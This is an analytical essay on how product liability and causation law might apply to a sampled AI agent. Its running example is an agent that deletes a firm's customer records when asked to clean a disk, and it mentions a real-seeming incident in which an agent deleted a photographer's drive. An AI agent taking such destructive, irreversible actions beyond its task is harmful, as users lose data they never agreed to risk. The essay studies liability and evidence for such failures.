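US law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The rules for the other two depend on what was reasonable, so they work much like negligence.

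The standard example of a manufacturing defect is a cracked bottle, where an inspector with good enough equipment could find the crack before anyone opened the bottle. Inspection would reveal no difference between firm A's agent and firm B's, because both firms received the same model, settings and software. Yet the deletion departed from what the deployer meant the agent to do.

The deployer's omission of the confirmation step looks like a design defect. Adding the step would have prevented nine in ten deletions for $2 a run, so firm A can point to a reasonable alternative design. But nobody designed the agent to delete customer records, and an engineer can't find the flaw in the agent's design the way they could find a weak rung in a ladder's drawings. The flaw shows up only in how often the agent deletes records over many runs.

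A warning from the deployer that the agent deletes the wrong records in about 1 run in 1,000 might also have led firm A to make a backup first. Firm A would have learned almost nothing from a notice that "AI can make mistakes." But even with the specific warning, it could not have known which run would go wrong, and a court may think that a company that can remove most of a risk for $2 should do so instead of warning about it.

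### One bad output or one risky design

Whether the manufacturing or the design rule applies depends on what a court treats as the product. If a court treated each output as a separate product, the agent would resemble a bottling plant, and the run at firm A would be the one bottle in a thousand that left with a crack. The deployer would have to pay for every deletion, however rare, and however hard it had tried to prevent them.

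This approach protects victims well, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a manufacturing defect normally has to exist when the product leaves the seller, and firm A's harmful run didn't exist when the deployer sold the agent. The deployer has a weaker defence on this point if it runs the agent on its own servers, because it then produces each output and delivers it almost at once. The second weakness is that most outputs have no specification to depart from. A disk-cleaning agent clearly shouldn't delete customer records, but it's much harder to say whether a clumsy email or a mediocre investment plan departs from the intended design. A court that treated every disappointing output as a possible manufacturing defect would have to decide such cases.

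Alternatively, a court could treat the whole distribution of outputs as the design. On this view, the deployer sold both firms the same dangerous product, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ruinous output on each run. The court would decide whether that chance was too high. Firm A would have to prove the harm rate, but it wouldn't have to explain why its own run went wrong.

The second approach describes the technology more accurately, since the same software ran at both firms. But it gives victims less, because a customer who loses records to an agent with an acceptable harm rate gets nothing, even though the loss is just as large. European courts have faced the same choice in cases about blood, pacemakers and artificial hips.

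### Infected blood

The English High Court's decision in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001) best supports the first approach. The case involved 114 people seeking compensation for hepatitis C they had caught from blood transfusions. Doctors knew some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period covered by the claims, no test could identify the infected bags. Routine screening began in Britain only in September 1991.

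The claimants relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 rather than alleging negligence. The Act put a 1985 European directive into British law. Under it, a product is defective if it's less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

The blood authorities argued that every bag carried the same risk, so an infected bag was no more defective than a clean one. Mr Justice Burton called this approach "very philosophical" and pointed out that a tyre maker could say the same if one tyre in a million had a weak spot. Infected bags differed from the ones the authorities meant to supply, which made them "non-standard" products. He held that patients, who didn't know about the risk, were not entitled to expect a form of Russian roulette.

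The authorities also argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions. Burton held that it was irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the infections, or at what cost, because considering those questions would reintroduce a negligence test. He had just heard roughly 20 days of evidence on what the authorities should have done, and wrote that such an inquiry was, for all practical purposes, about fault.

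The remaining defence, under the 1985 directive, excuses a producer if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Burton held that this covers only unknown risks, so producers who know that some of their items are dangerous supply them at their own risk, even if they can't tell which ones. A German court had ruled similarly about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a crack nobody could have detected. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), the British government decided not to appeal against Burton's judgment.

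A deployer that knows its agent's harm rate is in a similar position to the blood authorities. It knows that about ten in 10,000 runs will destroy somebody's records, but it can't tell beforehand which runs. On Burton's reasoning, that inability is no defence, and the cost of the confirmation step is irrelevant.

But the analogy is imperfect, because an infected bag differs from a clean one before it reaches the patient, while firm A's agent is identical to firm B's. Burton decided whether a product was non-standard by comparing it with others of the same type from the same producer. If the product is the agent, it is standard. Burton would then have compared it with similar agents on the market, still without considering what the deployer could have done differently. His ruling helps firm A only if a court first decides that each run is a separate item.

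### Pacemakers with a shared risk

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered products that nobody had shown to be individually faulty. Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015) reports that the company's German arm warned doctors in 2005 that a seal in some of its pacemakers might gradually degrade and cause the battery to run down early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Surgeons replaced patients' pacemakers, and Courthouse News notes that nobody tested the originals before they were destroyed.

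The court held that if a pacemaker model has a potential defect, every device of that model can count as defective. A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices* explains that claimants don't need to prove a fault in each device, and that the manufacturer has to pay for replacements needed to restore the expected level of safety. The court relied on how much patients depend on a pacemaker. In a passage quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *Don't skip a beat*, it said the lack of safety lay in the devices' "abnormal potential for damage".

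This reasoning fits the second approach, in which the court judges the distribution. It fits a sampled agent even better than it fits a pacemaker. Some of the replaced pacemakers probably had good seals, so the court treated sound devices as defective because of the group they belonged to. But every copy of the two firms' agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deleting the records. Firm B's copy is therefore as defective as firm A's, although firm B has suffered no loss and probably couldn't recover the cost of making the agent safer.

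The harder part of the test is deciding what counts as "abnormal", because a risk is abnormal only in comparison with something. A court might tolerate a higher failure rate in a disk-cleaning agent than in a pacemaker, because people rely on a pacemaker to stay alive. An agent that fails in 1 run in 1,000 has an abnormal potential for damage if most competing agents ask before deleting anything and fail in 1 run in 10,000, but not if they all fail about as often as it does.

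### Why the hip cases moved away from the blood ruling

English judges later applied the 1987 Act to artificial hips, some of which fail early however well the manufacturer makes them. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a man's artificial hip fractured three years after surgeons implanted it. The manufacturer had received reports of 26 stem fractures among nearly 133,000 sold, or about 1 in 5,100, and the leaflet supplied with the hip listed this kind of failure.

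Mr Justice Hickinbottom found no defect. He thought safety is always relative, because no effective medical product is free of risk. He called Burton's division of products into standard and non-standard "unnecessary and undesirable". He would let a court consider a product's benefits, its cost and how easily the producer could have avoided the risk. He observed that nobody calls an ordinary car defective because it lacks bullet-proof glass, though the glass would make it safer.

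He also distinguished what people expect from what they are entitled to expect. Suppose a surgeon warns a patient that a back operation carries a 1% risk of paralysis. The patient doesn't expect to wake up paralysed, but isn't entitled to expect that it won't happen. Similarly, firm A didn't expect to lose its records, but it might not have been entitled to expect perfect safety if the deployer had disclosed a low harm rate and taken sensible precautions.

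The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018), a summary of the judgment, describes claims by 312 people with metal-on-metal artificial hips, who tried to prove that the whole product line was too risky. The hips shed tiny metal particles in normal use, and some patients react badly to them. The judge held that this tendency wasn't itself a defect. The claimants could still have won by showing that their hips were materially more likely than a comparable hip to fail within ten years, but after a four-month trial she found that they hadn't shown this.

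The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in *Hastings* (2022), about a man whose metal hip needed replacing after three years. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Hastings v Finsbury and Stryker* (2022), both sides accepted that the early failure alone didn't make the hip defective, because some hips of every kind need replacing within ten years. The agreed statistics didn't show an unacceptable failure rate either. Hastings relied instead on doctors' concerns, safety notices and the product's withdrawal from the market, but he lost. Cooley's *UK Supreme Court rules on whether a product is defective* notes that the court endorsed two earlier decisions on the test for a defect, *Wilkes* and *Gee*.

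To win such a case, Firm A would have to show that the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect, most likely by comparing it with another agent. Proof that the agent deleted the firm's records would not be enough. Agents are much easier to compare than artificial hips, which take years to fail. If an expert ran the two firms' agent and a rival with a confirmation step 10,000 times each, a typical result would be ten deletions by the firms' agent and one by the rival. If the two agents were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time. A test of 1,000 runs each would probably produce one deletion or none, too few to show which agent was safer.

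Under the hip cases, firm A could also mention the $2 step, which Burton would have excluded. An easily avoided risk is harder to defend. This makes the English test somewhat like negligence, but the court still judges the agent and not the conduct of the deployer's staff, so the deployer could lose even if its engineers had reasonably believed the agent was safe.

### Judging the whole fleet

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has proposed judging them by the safety of the whole fleet. All cars of a given model run the same software, so their combined record shows how safely that software drives. One car's record doesn't prove that the design is safe or defective, because whether that car crashes depends partly on chance.

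A fleet-wide test suits agents because their operators can count both runs and failures. The result depends heavily on what a court compares the agent with. Suppose that people who clean such disks by hand delete customer records 1 time in 500. The two firms' agent does so half as often, so it passes a comparison with people. But it fails a comparison with agents that ask for confirmation, because it deletes records ten times as often as they do. Human performance is a reasonable standard when a machine first replaces people, but it becomes too lenient once buyers can choose among much safer machines.

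An average can also hide a group of customers for whom the product is very dangerous. A fleet of cars might have an excellent record overall but regularly fail to recognise people in wheelchairs. That record would be a weak defence against a claim by an injured wheelchair user, as an agent's average would be against a claim by a customer whose unusual folder layout triggers a deletion every time. A court should judge safety for each recognisable group of users as well as overall.

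These comparisons need experts, access to the agent and thousands of runs. A small firm that has just lost its customer records may not be able to afford any of them.

### The malfunction doctrine

Many US states follow the malfunction doctrine, which lets an obvious failure serve as evidence of a defect without proof of what exactly went wrong. If a new car bursts into flames while parked, its owner can put the case to a jury without identifying a faulty wire. The jury may then infer a defect or accept another explanation.

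Negligence law has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Ramakrishnan thinks its existing versions are too vague for AI. One version applies when the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury, but control is weak evidence of whether a model's developer was careless. Another applies to accidents that ordinarily result from negligence by people like the defendant, and he thinks courts need more guidance on which model failures fit that description.

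He suggests two possible triggers: behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, and behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. Firm A could use the second to get its case to a jury without calling an expert on the deployer's methods.

Ramakrishnan's practical reason is that independent experts are hard to find. Many people who test leading models used to work for the companies that make them, and some may still own shares. Testing groups also depend on those companies for access to the models. An expert may therefore hesitate to testify against one of these companies.

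However, a chance failure isn't always good evidence of carelessness. A parked car almost never catches fire unless something is wrong with it, but even the agent with a confirmation step deletes records in 1 run in 10,000. So the strength of a single deletion as evidence of carelessness depends on how many deployers use the step. Suppose all deployers handle the same number of runs, and a court knows only that one of their agents has deleted a customer's records.

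| Deployers that use the confirmation step | Chance that the agent in question lacked it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% |
| 9 in 10 | 53% |
| 19 in 20 | 34% |

The doctrine becomes less reliable as an industry becomes more careful. When half of deployers are careless, a deletion is strong evidence of carelessness, but when nearly all are careful, most deletions come from careful deployers because they carry out most of the runs.

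This is a good reason to treat the inference as rebuttable rather than reject it. The deployer can quickly show whether its agent had a confirmation step, and it can produce its test results. Firm A may be unable to get this evidence without a lawsuit. Letting the case proceed pressures the deployer to explain its records.

### Whether strict liability taxes improvement

Under most of these tests, the two firms' agent would be defective as the deployer sold it. The tests give different results for an agent that has the confirmation step but still deletes someone's records.

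| Test | Without the step (1 in 1,000) | With the step (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Each output is a separate item | Defective whenever it deletes records | Defective whenever it deletes records |
| Reasonable alternative design | Defective, because the step costs $2 | Not defective, unless another cheap precaution was available |
| Comparison with other agents, as in the pacemaker and hip cases | Defective if similar agents are much safer | Probably not defective |
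| Comparison with people who fail 1 time in 500 | Not defective | Not defective |

People who oppose treating each output as a separate item argue that it discourages firms from switching to safer methods. Cleaning the disk by hand has an expected loss of $100 each time, compared with $5 for the agent with the step. A deployer that has to pay for every deletion will add about $5 to the price of each run. A firm that does the job by hand doesn't pay this charge and may overlook the cost of its own mistakes. Because the manual method looks cheaper, some firms will keep using it despite its having twenty times the expected loss.

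In return for the charge, the customer gets compensation worth about $5. A firm that understood both risks would still choose the agent. A deployer liable for every deletion would still have reason to add the step, because it would pay about $50 a run in compensation without the step and $7 with it ($2 for the step and $5 in compensation).

The objection is stronger when courts apply a strict rule to manufacturing defects and a more lenient one to design defects. A deployer that builds a safeguard intends it to stop every wrong deletion. Each wrong deletion that gets through departs from that intention, so a court could call it a manufacturing defect and make the deployer pay even if its design was reasonable. A deployer with no safeguard would pay only if a victim proved that its design was unreasonable. If victims proved this in one case out of ten, the deployer without a safeguard would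 pay $5 a run and the deployer with one would pay $7, so the law would reward companies for leaving safeguards out.

One reply is to judge both agents by the safety that consumers can properly expect after an adequate warning. Consumers don't expect perfection from a safeguard if they know it only reduces a risk. A disclosed rate of 1 deletion in 10,000 runs might then be acceptable, but 1 in 1,000 would not be if a $2 step could prevent most of the deletions. The careful deployer would no longer pay damages for every failure of a safeguard that its rival never built.

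This reply works only if the warning is specific and companies can't escape liability for any risk they like by warning about it. Few customers know what failure rate to expect from an agent, so a company could shape their expectations in its own favour. A court should therefore consider the measured failure rate and the available alternatives as well as the warning. Under this test, a customer of the careful deployer who is harmed by a chance failure bears the loss unless a contract or insurance covers it. Treating each output as a separate item would spare that customer the loss but make every run somewhat more expensive.

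### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. But if a later software update changes an agent substantially, for instance by giving it an unforeseen purpose and a new hazard, the updated agent counts as newly on the market. Agents change so often that many may soon come under the new rules.

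Under the Directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, which settles a question that *Garcia* left partly open. The provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Free, open-source software falls outside the rules unless someone supplies it commercially. Information isn't a product, so it is awkward to treat each of an agent's outputs as one. Because the product is the software, which can do damage when it runs, European courts will probably judge the agent as a whole.

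A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. They can't find a defect merely because a better product exists. A rival's release of a better agent would therefore not by itself make the deployer's agent defective, but the lack of any check before an irreversible deletion would still count against it.

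Under Recital 32 of the Directive, companies stay responsible for the harm if they build a product capable of "unexpected behaviour" and it then injures someone or destroys their property. This passage seems written for unpredictable agents, but it follows a sentence about products that learn or acquire new features after their release, and the two firms' agent does neither. Its tendency to delete records was there from the start, and only the timing was random. A victim's lawyer would do better to rely on another part of the same recital, which recognises a legitimate expectation that software design will prevent hazardous behaviour. Neither part is binding, because recitals explain a directive's purpose while its articles contain the binding rules.

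The recital makes it harder for a deployer to argue that sampling made a deletion unpredictable and so nobody is responsible for it. It doesn't make every unexpected action a defect, since a victim still has to meet the general test.

Like the pacemaker ruling, the Directive lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. If courts follow Burton on this point, the defence won't help a deployer that knew about the deletions but couldn't predict which run would cause one. It also won't help a deployer that never tested its agent, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every possible side effect or by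 adding a contract term that excludes liability. Separate rules make a defect easier to prove, for example after an obvious malfunction.

Even so, firm A could not use the Directive, which gives rights only to natural persons and excludes the destruction of data used even partly for professional purposes. A private customer whose family photographs the agent deleted could claim, unless they could restore the pictures from a backup at no cost. If the new rules had applied to the Antigravity deletion, the claim of its user, a photographer from Greece, would have depended on which pictures were on the drive. Firm A would instead have to rely on national law, such as its contract with the deployer or a negligence claim. For negligence, it would have to prove that the missing confirmation step caused its loss, although the agent sometimes deletes records even with the step in place.

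## Proving that someone's choice caused the harm

The missing confirmation step may not have caused firm A's loss. Even with the step in place, the agent deletes customer records in 1 run in 10,000, and firm A's run could have been one of those. To win a negligence claim, firm A has to prove that the deployer's carelessness caused the loss, not just that the deployer's agent did. Ramakrishnan says scholars sometimes call this "tortious-aspect causation".

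Courts normally apply the but-for test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the careless act. *Causality and Association* (2007) cites *March v Stramare*, an Australian case in which the court treated this as the common law's approach when a harm has a single cause. In common law countries, Firm A has to show only that causation is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. Herbosch points out that some other legal systems require close to 90%.

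Chance makes the but-for test hard to apply because almost anything can look like a cause. Suppose firm A's employee had entered the prompt a minute later. The agent would have drawn different random numbers and, with a probability of 99.9%, left the records alone. In that sense the timing caused the harm, yet nobody would hold the employee responsible for it. The test has to separate the effect of a choice from the effect of drawing new random numbers. An investigator can do this by comparing harm rates over many runs with and without the choice, or by holding the random numbers fixed and changing only the choice.

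### Nine deletions in ten

Of the ten deletions expected in 10,000 runs, nine are due to the missing confirmation step. If nothing distinguishes firm A from the other victims, the probability that the omission caused its loss is 90%. In general, if the harm rate is p₁ with the careless choice and p₀ without it,

$$\text{share of harm due to the choice} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction. It exceeds 50% when the choice more than doubles the harm rate. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a 2004 case about silicone breast implants in which a US federal court required evidence of a doubled risk. Leaving out the step multiplied the two firms' risk by ten, so the case against firm A easily meets that standard.

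Evidence about firm A itself can raise or lower the 90%. The confirmation step protects a customer only if the person who reads the request refuses it. Firm A's employee will probably testify that he would have refused, but he has an incentive to say so even if it isn't true. Courts face the same difficulty when a company fails to warn of a danger. Ramakrishnan explains that judges have developed a "heeding presumption", which lets a case reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that the victim would have followed a warning. A confirmation request is a kind of warning, so firm A could argue for the same treatment. The deployer could reply with logs showing that the employee approved every earlier request within a second.

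Firm A's case would be weaker if it complained only that the deployer had failed to test the agent. A test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly have revealed the deletions, but firm A would also have to show that the deployer would have acted on the results. If the chance that the deployer would have added the step was only 50%, the probability of causation would fall to 45%, and the claim would fail.

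### A third of the harm and no successful claims

Suppose a different deployer runs an open model on its own computers, so it can set the temperature. At a sensible setting, and with every reasonable safeguard, its agent deletes records in 10 of every 10,000 runs. The deployer carelessly raises the temperature, and the agent then deletes records in 15 of every 10,000 runs.

By the same formula, the higher temperature accounts for a third of the deletions. None of the 15 victims can show that it probably caused their own loss, so every claim fails. If each loss is $50,000, the deployer has added $250,000 of damage over 10,000 runs and pays nothing. In the confirmation-step case, the all-or-nothing rule makes the deployer pay slightly too much. It pays $500,000 for all ten losses, although its omission added only $450,000.

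Even the one-third figure is hard to establish. If an expert ran the agent 10,000 times at each temperature and counted 15 and 10 deletions, a difference at least that large would occur about 42% of the time even if temperature had no effect. The expert would need about 78,000 runs at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

Courts disagree about whether a victim always has to show a doubled risk. *Causality and Association* finds as much legal authority against a strict requirement as for one. In *Seltsam*, an Australian case about asbestos and kidney cancer, the plaintiff argued that asbestos caused the cancer, although the relative risk was below 2. The court accepted that statistical evidence, alone or combined with other evidence, can establish causation for an individual.

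Another reason not to treat doubling as a strict rule is that a third is only the lowest probability of causation that fits the two harm rates, and the true figure may be higher. If 10,000 sets of random numbers were each used for one run at the higher temperature and one at the lower, fifteen sets would lead to a deletion at the higher temperature and ten at the lower, but the ten need not be among the fifteen.

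| Sets that lead to a deletion at both temperatures | Deletions the lower temperature would have prevented | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| 5 | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| 0 | 15 of 15 | 100% |

In the last row, the higher temperature also saved ten customers who would have lost their records at the lower one. Harm rates can't show which row is correct. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that when a risk less than doubles, the probability of causation may still be above 50%, but a court can't be sure that it is. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains that scientific evidence can at best give a range for this probability. For the higher temperature, the range is 33% to 100%. The victims still lose because they bear the burden of proof, but the court hasn't found that the higher temperature was probably harmless.

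### What courts do when ordinary proof fails

Courts have met this problem before, mostly in cases about medicine and dangerous substances, and have sometimes relaxed the rules.

One approach is to compensate people for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to investigate a patient's stomach trouble, which turned out to be cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was negligent. He would probably have died anyway, so under the ordinary rule his family would have received nothing for his death. The state's highest court treated the lost chance as a harm in itself and allowed 37.5% of full damages. Herbosch thinks this doctrine could help people harmed by AI, but notes that courts mainly apply it to medical malpractice.

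The doctrine produces odd results for rare failures. Raising the temperature reduced each customer's chance of a safe run from 99.90% to 99.85%. The Massachusetts formula multiplies the full loss by the reduction in the chance, which gives $25. By that measure, every customer lost $25, including those whose records survived, and that is too little for anyone to sue over.

Courts can also let a jury infer causation from the increased risk. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to show that the correct dose would not have made her ill. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. On this reasoning, all 15 victims could recover full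 damages.

Ramakrishnan considers this rule especially favourable to plaintiffs but finds similar leniency throughout negligence law. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing, and the captain made no attempt to rescue him. The shipping company had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. The objection is that such a rule can make defendants pay for harm they didn't add; the temperature deployer, for example, would pay $750,000 for $250,000 of extra damage.

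Proportional liability avoids that overpayment. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over cancer she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she couldn't identify which company had made it. The Supreme Court of California held that manufacturers could be liable in proportion to their market shares. A court could similarly make the temperature deployer pay a third of each loss.

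| Rule | What each customer receives | Total over 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nothing | $0 |
| Lost chance, applied literally | $25 for all 10,000 customers | $250,000 |
| Inference from increased risk | $50,000 for each of the 15 victims | $750,000 |
| Proportional share | $16,667 for each of the 15 victims | $250,000 |

The deployer's case differs from *Sindell*, where the court had to decide which manufacturer should pay for harm from the same kind of drug. Here, some of the 15 customers might have lost their records even if the deployer had been careful. Those customers would receive money for a loss the deployer may not have caused, and customers whose loss it did cause would receive only a third of what they lost. Still, proportional liability suits a sampled agent well, because an investigator can estimate the deployer's share of the harm. It also makes the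 deployer pay for the five deletions it added overall, whichever row of the overlap table is correct.

### Replaying a run with the same random numbers

If the deployer kept detailed records, an investigator may be able to find out what would have happened in firm A's own run if the random draw had stayed the same and only the prompt or setting had changed. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) formalizes the question as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the choice, given that both occurred.

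A technique called Gumbel-max makes the separation explicit. The program draws a random number g for every token from a bell-shaped distribution with a long upper tail, adds it to the token's score divided by the temperature, and picks the highest total:

$$\text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}+g_i\right)$$

This produces the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. In the earlier example, "cache" had a score of 5 and "customers" a score of 2. Suppose the random numbers are 0.2 and 3.5.

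| Temperature | Total for "cache" | Total for "customers" | Chosen folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 | "customers" |
| 0.5 | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 | 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 | "cache" |

With these random numbers, the higher temperature caused the deletion. If the number for "customers" had been 7, the agent would have chosen that folder at either temperature, so the setting would have made no difference.

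Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built this technique into two small open models. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure but loses everyone she loves. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The story diverged after a few tokens when the model used new random numbers, but followed the first version for longer when it reused the original ones. Even then the ending changed, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 altered outputs, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original.

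If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator with access to the model can generate numbers that would have produced the observed text, then use them to see what an altered model would have written (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*). Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so this method gives a range of possible answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers with different models, which could help show whether a safer model would also have issued the delete command.

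### Why the answer depends on the drawing method

Two programs can give every token the same probability and still differ in what they would have chosen under other instructions. Suppose an agent choosing what to delete gives "cache" a probability of 50%, "customers" 10% and "logs" 40%, and picks "customers". The victim argues that better instructions would have changed the probabilities to 60%, 10% and 30%. The chance of choosing "customers" is 10% either way, so repeated runs would show no effect on that choice, but the better instructions might still have prevented this particular deletion.

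| How the program draws a token | Chance that better instructions would have prevented this deletion |
|---|---|
| One number from 0 to 1, tokens in the order "cache", "customers", "logs" | 100% |
| One number from 0 to 1, tokens in the order "customers", "cache", "logs" | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 9% |

In the first row, a number between 0.5 and 0.6 produced "customers", but with the better instructions, every number below 0.6 produces "cache". In the second row, numbers below 0.1 produce "customers" under both sets of instructions.

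Ravfogel and colleagues point out that probabilities alone can't settle such questions, so an investigator has to specify how the program samples. Gumbel-max is a common assumption, but *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of replay always increases the probability of the token that actually came up. In a lawsuit over a harmful token, this helps the defendant by raising the probability that the harm would have happened anyway. Chatzi and colleagues also tested a program that draws one number from 0 to 1, and its replayed texts were less similar to the originals than those from Gumbel-max.

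If the logs record which method the program used, nobody has to assume one. But the result could still depend on the order an engineer happened to list the vocabulary in, which seems a poor reason to award or deny $50,000. A court should trust a replay more when different methods agree, as they do when there are only two possible tokens.

In a long run, once a changed prompt produces a different command, the saved random numbers apply to choices the agent never faced in the original run. From then on, an investigator learns little more from the replay than from a single new run.

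The practical alternative is to rerun the agent many times with fresh random numbers. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) alters one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and measures how much the failure rate changes. Shah observes that the agent usually decides on a harmful action at a different step from the one that carries it out. In a constructed test where two steps jointly caused the failure, the method assigned them almost equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned an uninvolved step about zero.

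*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test, which counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns failure into success. That test would implicate almost every early step of firm A's run, because a rerun from near the beginning succeeds about 999 times in 1,000 whatever the investigator changes. Success after replacing a step therefore doesn't show that the step caused the failure, just as success at a different time wouldn't show that the time on the clock caused it.

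### Formal definitions of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what someone did with what they could have done. If the safer option costs c more, the degree of blameworthiness relative to that option is

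$$(p_1-p_0)\times\frac{N-c}{N}$$

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of harm that the person assigned to the two options before acting, assuming those beliefs were reasonable. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. With N at $50, leaving out the $2 step scores 0.0009 × 0.96, or about 0.00086. If the step cost $45, the score would fall to 0.00009.

The deployer gets the same score for firm A as for firm B, because the formula doesn't include what happened afterwards. The score also depends on how we describe the harm. It is tiny for a single run, but if the harm is "at least one deletion in 10,000 runs", the difference in probability is about 0.37 before adjusting for cost.

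In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) also requires that the action actually caused the outcome. The person must also have believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely or, if no action could do that, would have made them less likely to be its cause. In one example, two assassins shoot at the same victim. The first bullet kills him, and he collapses before the second can hit. The second assassin's act is still blameworthy, but he isn't responsible for the death. Similarly, the deployer can be responsible for a deletion at firm A but not at firm B, where none occurred.

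Beckers designed his definition for AI systems, but it can also apply to a company. It doesn't solve the problem of proof, because deciding whether an action caused an outcome under this definition requires a complete description of the situation, including the value of every random factor. For a sampled agent, that means knowing the random draws and how the program used them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula requires only probabilities, so a court could use it to compare how careless two deployers were without knowing whether either caused a particular loss.

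### Which records make proof possible

Firm A has its own prompt and whatever remains on its disk. Other companies usually hold the rest of the evidence.

| Record | What it helps to show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, files and tool results | What information the agent had | User and deployer |
| Model version, instructions and sampling settings | Which agent to rerun | Deployer and developer |
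| Full text of the run, including hidden reasoning | Where the run became dangerous | Deployer or developer |
| Random number generator's state at each token, and the drawing method | Whether another choice would have changed this run | Whoever runs the model |
| Responses to earlier confirmation requests | Whether the missing step would have worked | Deployer, if it has used such a step |
| Test results with and without the safeguard | The share of harm due to leaving it out | Deployer and developer |

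Saving only the seed may not be enough to replay a run with one token changed. If an investigator changes a token halfway through and restarts the random number generator from its original seed, the program will reuse the run's first random numbers for the tokens after the change. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the generator's state at each token, which takes far less storage than saving a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary.

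The company running the model also has to control rounding. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites tests in which regenerating an output with fixed sampling settings reproduced more than 98% of its tokens, but even one mismatched token could change which folder an agent acts on. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that guards against such mismatches by checking each token with a repeatable calculation before releasing it to the user.

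*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* also proposes that providers state in advance whether they can reproduce an output exactly, approximately or not at all. *DiFR* (2025) calls for standard sampling methods so outsiders can check outputs. It cautions that speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by drafting several tokens ahead, may require extra records.

Companies may prefer not to keep such evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer offering a model through its own servers can log how people use it, while victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that the attacker used a particular open model. Requiring proof of causation can therefore favor developers who release their models openly, even though open release is riskier. Herbosch suggests either making logging part of developers' and deployers' duty of care or shifting the burden of proof to them, which would encourage them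 to keep detailed logs. The EU's AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems.

An American case offers a precedent for shifting the burden of proof. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) concerned a father and son who drowned, with no witnesses, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. California's highest court made the motel prove that its violations hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. If a deployer carelessly fails to keep logs, firm A could argue that the deployer has similarly removed both a safeguard and the evidence of whether it would have worked.

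### How the new European rules help claimants

If the agent deleted a private customer's family photographs, the customer could rely on rules that aren't available to firm A. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. A court can require the defendant to present that evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when it is a log of thousands of tokens.

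Defendants may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence, but this probably doesn't oblige a deployer to run its agent another 10,000 times. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The deployer can also request evidence from the customer, such as the contents of the disk.

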